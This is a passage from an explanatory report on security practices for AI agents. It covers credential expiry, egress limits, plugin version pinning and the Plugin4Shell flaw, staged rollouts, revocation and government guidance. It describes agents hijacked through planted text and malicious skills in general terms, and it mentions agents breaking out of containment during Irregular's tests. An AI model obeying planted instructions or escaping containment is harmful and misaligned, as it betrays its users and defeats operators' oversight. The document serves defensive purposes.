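Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. If a token lasts an hour and someone steals it at a random moment, it has 30 minutes left on average. That would stop a criminal who collects tokens to sell a week later, but it does little against a program that uses a token within seconds. Expiry also doesn't stop an attacker who controls the agent through planted text, because the agent keeps receiving new tokens.

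All 40 assistants share the system that issues the tokens, so they all stop if it breaks. The office also has to find every credential its agents hold. The NCSC's list includes access keys, permissions granted through consent screens and sessions that are still logged in. Replacing a key every hour achieves little if the agent's browser stays logged in to the same account for months.

### Limits on outgoing connections

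Blocking connections to unknown addresses can prevent an agent from sending out stolen data and a skill from downloading a harmful program. Most of the ClawHavoc skills needed such a download. The NCSC recommends denying connections by default where possible and allowing the ones a task requires.

Approving sites in advance takes little work for an agent that files invoices in one accounting system. An agent that compares removal firms would need approval for each firm's site, including the fraudulent one. Popular services are also a problem because an attacker can have an account on the same file-sharing site as the victim. For some connections, the NCSC suggests "service-aware" proxies, which relay the agent's traffic and can take account of the action the agent requests. Such a proxy could allow uploads to the company's own account and refuse others, but somebody has to write and maintain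 those rules for each service.

### Fixed versions and Plugin4Shell

An extension can change after someone reviews it, as the copied Paperclip skills did. Pinning ties an installation to one exact version. The marketplace's catalog records a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of the code, and the agent is supposed to install only that snapshot.

Red Hat notes that if a plugin isn't pinned to a specific version, anyone who reruns the installation gets whatever the publisher's main branch contains at that moment. Someone else may also have taken over the repository by then. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills affected 134,000 agents. However, a pinned plugin doesn't receive security fixes until somebody reviews the new version and changes the pin.

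On September 17, 2026, AIR disclosed that four coding agents had not enforced plugin version pins. Each agent requested the pinned version but never checked which version it had received. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, even to a company that had reviewed and pinned every plugin, and the agent would report that it had installed the reviewed version. The code ran with the user's permissions, without the user clicking anything.

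*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a fix that takes one line of code. After fetching the plugin, the agent identifies the version actually in the folder and stops if it doesn't match the pin. This check has to be in the agent because the agent does the fetching, while the marketplace only supplies the pin.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on September 27:

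| Agent | Status |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on June 16 |
| OpenAI Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it |

GitHub's documentation described pinned installations as immune to later changes in the repository, so Copilot users had good reason to think they were safe. Anthropic fixed the flaw quickly but didn't mention it in the release notes, so an administrator putting off the June update couldn't have learned from them that it was urgent. As of September 18, the flaw also had no CVE number, the public identifier that companies use to track vulnerabilities.

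The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline are agents that had the flaw, not agents known to have been attacked. AIR, which sells its own marketplace, also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem, but that is hard to accept because the Cline case came earlier. There is good evidence for the flaw itself, since OpenAI's public changelog describes the same fix.

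Even an enforced pin guarantees only that the plugin's code is the code somebody reviewed. The reviewer may have missed something, and the pin doesn't cover web pages that the plugin reads.

### Staged release

A staged release sends a change to a few systems first and waits before sending it to more. Suppose a company with 10,000 agents plans to send a new setting to 1% of them, then to 10%, then to all. If the setting is faulty and staff notice before the second stage, the fault reaches 100 agents instead of 10,000.

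The release tool should a halt a release automatically if too many of the first 100 agents crash or report errors, because a person could take minutes or hours to notice and react. The tool must control updates to settings and data files as well as new versions of the program. CrowdStrike's customers could not control updates to those files.

The method works much less well if the fault takes time to appear. Suppose each agent with the setting has a 1 in 500 chance of showing the fault on any given day, independently of the others. If n agents have the setting, the chance that at least one shows the fault within a day is

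1 − (499/500)ⁿ

| Stage | Agents with the setting | Chance of seeing the fault within a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 18% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 86% |
| All | 10,000 | Practically certain |

If the company waits one day at each stage, the fault has an 11% chance of getting past the first two stages and reaching everyone. The company would have to wait about 12 days to have a 90% chance of catching it among the first 100 agents. That wait may be fine for a new feature but is a long time to hold back a security fix. A separate fast route for urgent fixes would reduce the delay, though an error in one of those fixes would then spread just as fast.

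Some faults do nothing until an attacker uses them. If the new setting lets every email assistant send mail without approval, the first 100 will probably work normally, and their users may even prefer it. A longer trial won't reveal the fault unless an attacker targets one of those assistants during it. An attacker who knows about the fault can also wait until the release is complete.

The company therefore has to look for such faults deliberately. Testers can send planted instructions to the first 100 agents, and a program can compare each agent's permissions before and after the change. These agents should also resemble the rest, because a trial on office laptops would have missed a problem that appears only in Docker.

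ASD's ACSC recommends staging an agent's access, starting with little and adding more as its operators learn how it behaves. Unlike the company's staged release, which limits how many agents can do harm, this limits how much harm each agent can do.

### Tested revocation

After someone finds an error, revocation withdraws the credential, permission or release that caused it. A reliable way to check that a credential has been revoked is to try it and confirm that the service rejects it. Cline adopted this test after deleting the wrong token.

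An office can rehearse cutting off one assistant and time it. If doing this by hand takes five minutes, cutting off 40 assistants takes more than three hours, which is a good reason to automate it. But rehearsals interrupt work, and a tool that can disable every assistant at once could do so by mistake.

Closing an agent's window may not stop it. The NCSC advises organizations to make sure they can halt agents immediately, if necessary by restricting their network access and their connection to the model. An agent without its model can't choose another action, but a script it has already started may keep running.

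The office must then make sure the problem doesn't return when the agent restarts. ASD's ACSC recommends keeping earlier versions so operators can go back to one that behaved well. The restored version needs clean instruction files and memory as well as clean code, because lines like those devinism added can remain after someone deletes the skill.

### What the official guidance says

National agencies now recommend most of these practices, but none of the agent guidance described here is binding. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on May 1. The guidance's strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. An assistant that can read someone's whole mailbox would not meet that standard. The agencies recommend this caution until security methods and standards mature.

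In its interim August advice, the NCSC tells organizations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. It also asks them to make a named person responsible for each agent's operation. Formal guidance will replace this advice.

The newest document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the US government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used in model tests. One of the document's ten practices is to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume.

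The document is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. Its central term, a "control incident", covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. The break-ins during Irregular's tests would probably count, but an email assistant that obeyed a planted paragraph would not. An office using the document as a checklist would need to plan separately for prompt injections.

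Standards are less advanced. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), and invited comments until April 2 on how to identify agents and authorize their actions. The consultation paper, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), includes basic questions, such as how AI agents differ from other software agents.

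### What the platforms have changed

OpenClaw has become stricter in some ways since January, with scans of the skills on ClawHub and start-up checks on the Gateway's login. But its defaults for Docker networking and for messages between chat services have become more open, so upgrading for the security fixes may also grant permissions that the old version didn't.

Platforms are also becoming more alike. On August 6, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Vercel and the company behind Cursor published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format for packaging skills and the settings for MCP servers. The format will save developers work, and a security check written for it could protect users of many agents. But a malicious plugin could also reach more platforms without changes. Four companies had already made the same mistake in Plugin4Shell without sharing a format.

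### Who is responsible for a default?

ASD's ACSC addresses its design advice mainly to developers, and its advice on deployment and operation to vendors and operators. This division is reasonable, but it doesn't settle who is to blame when a default setting exposes someone.

The platform should be mostly responsible for its defaults, because it chooses them for everyone who never looks at the settings. OpenClaw doesn't know what each operator wants, which is a good argument for closed defaults. Operators soon notice when they have too little access, because something doesn't work, but they may never notice when they have too much. A warning in the documentation helps only a little, since people who accept every default are probably the least likely to read it.

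An organization takes on responsibility when it changes a default or chooses settings for its staff. Cline opened its agent to strangers, so the developers of the software it used are much less to blame for that setting. An administrator who gives 40 colleagues a template has also chosen their defaults and should check them as carefully as a platform would.

Users are responsible for choices they understood and could have refused, such as turning off approval prompts after a clear warning. The owner of the email assistant had no such choice about letting it send email if the consent screen offered the permissions only as a bundle. In that case, the company that designed the screen is mostly responsible for the permission to send.
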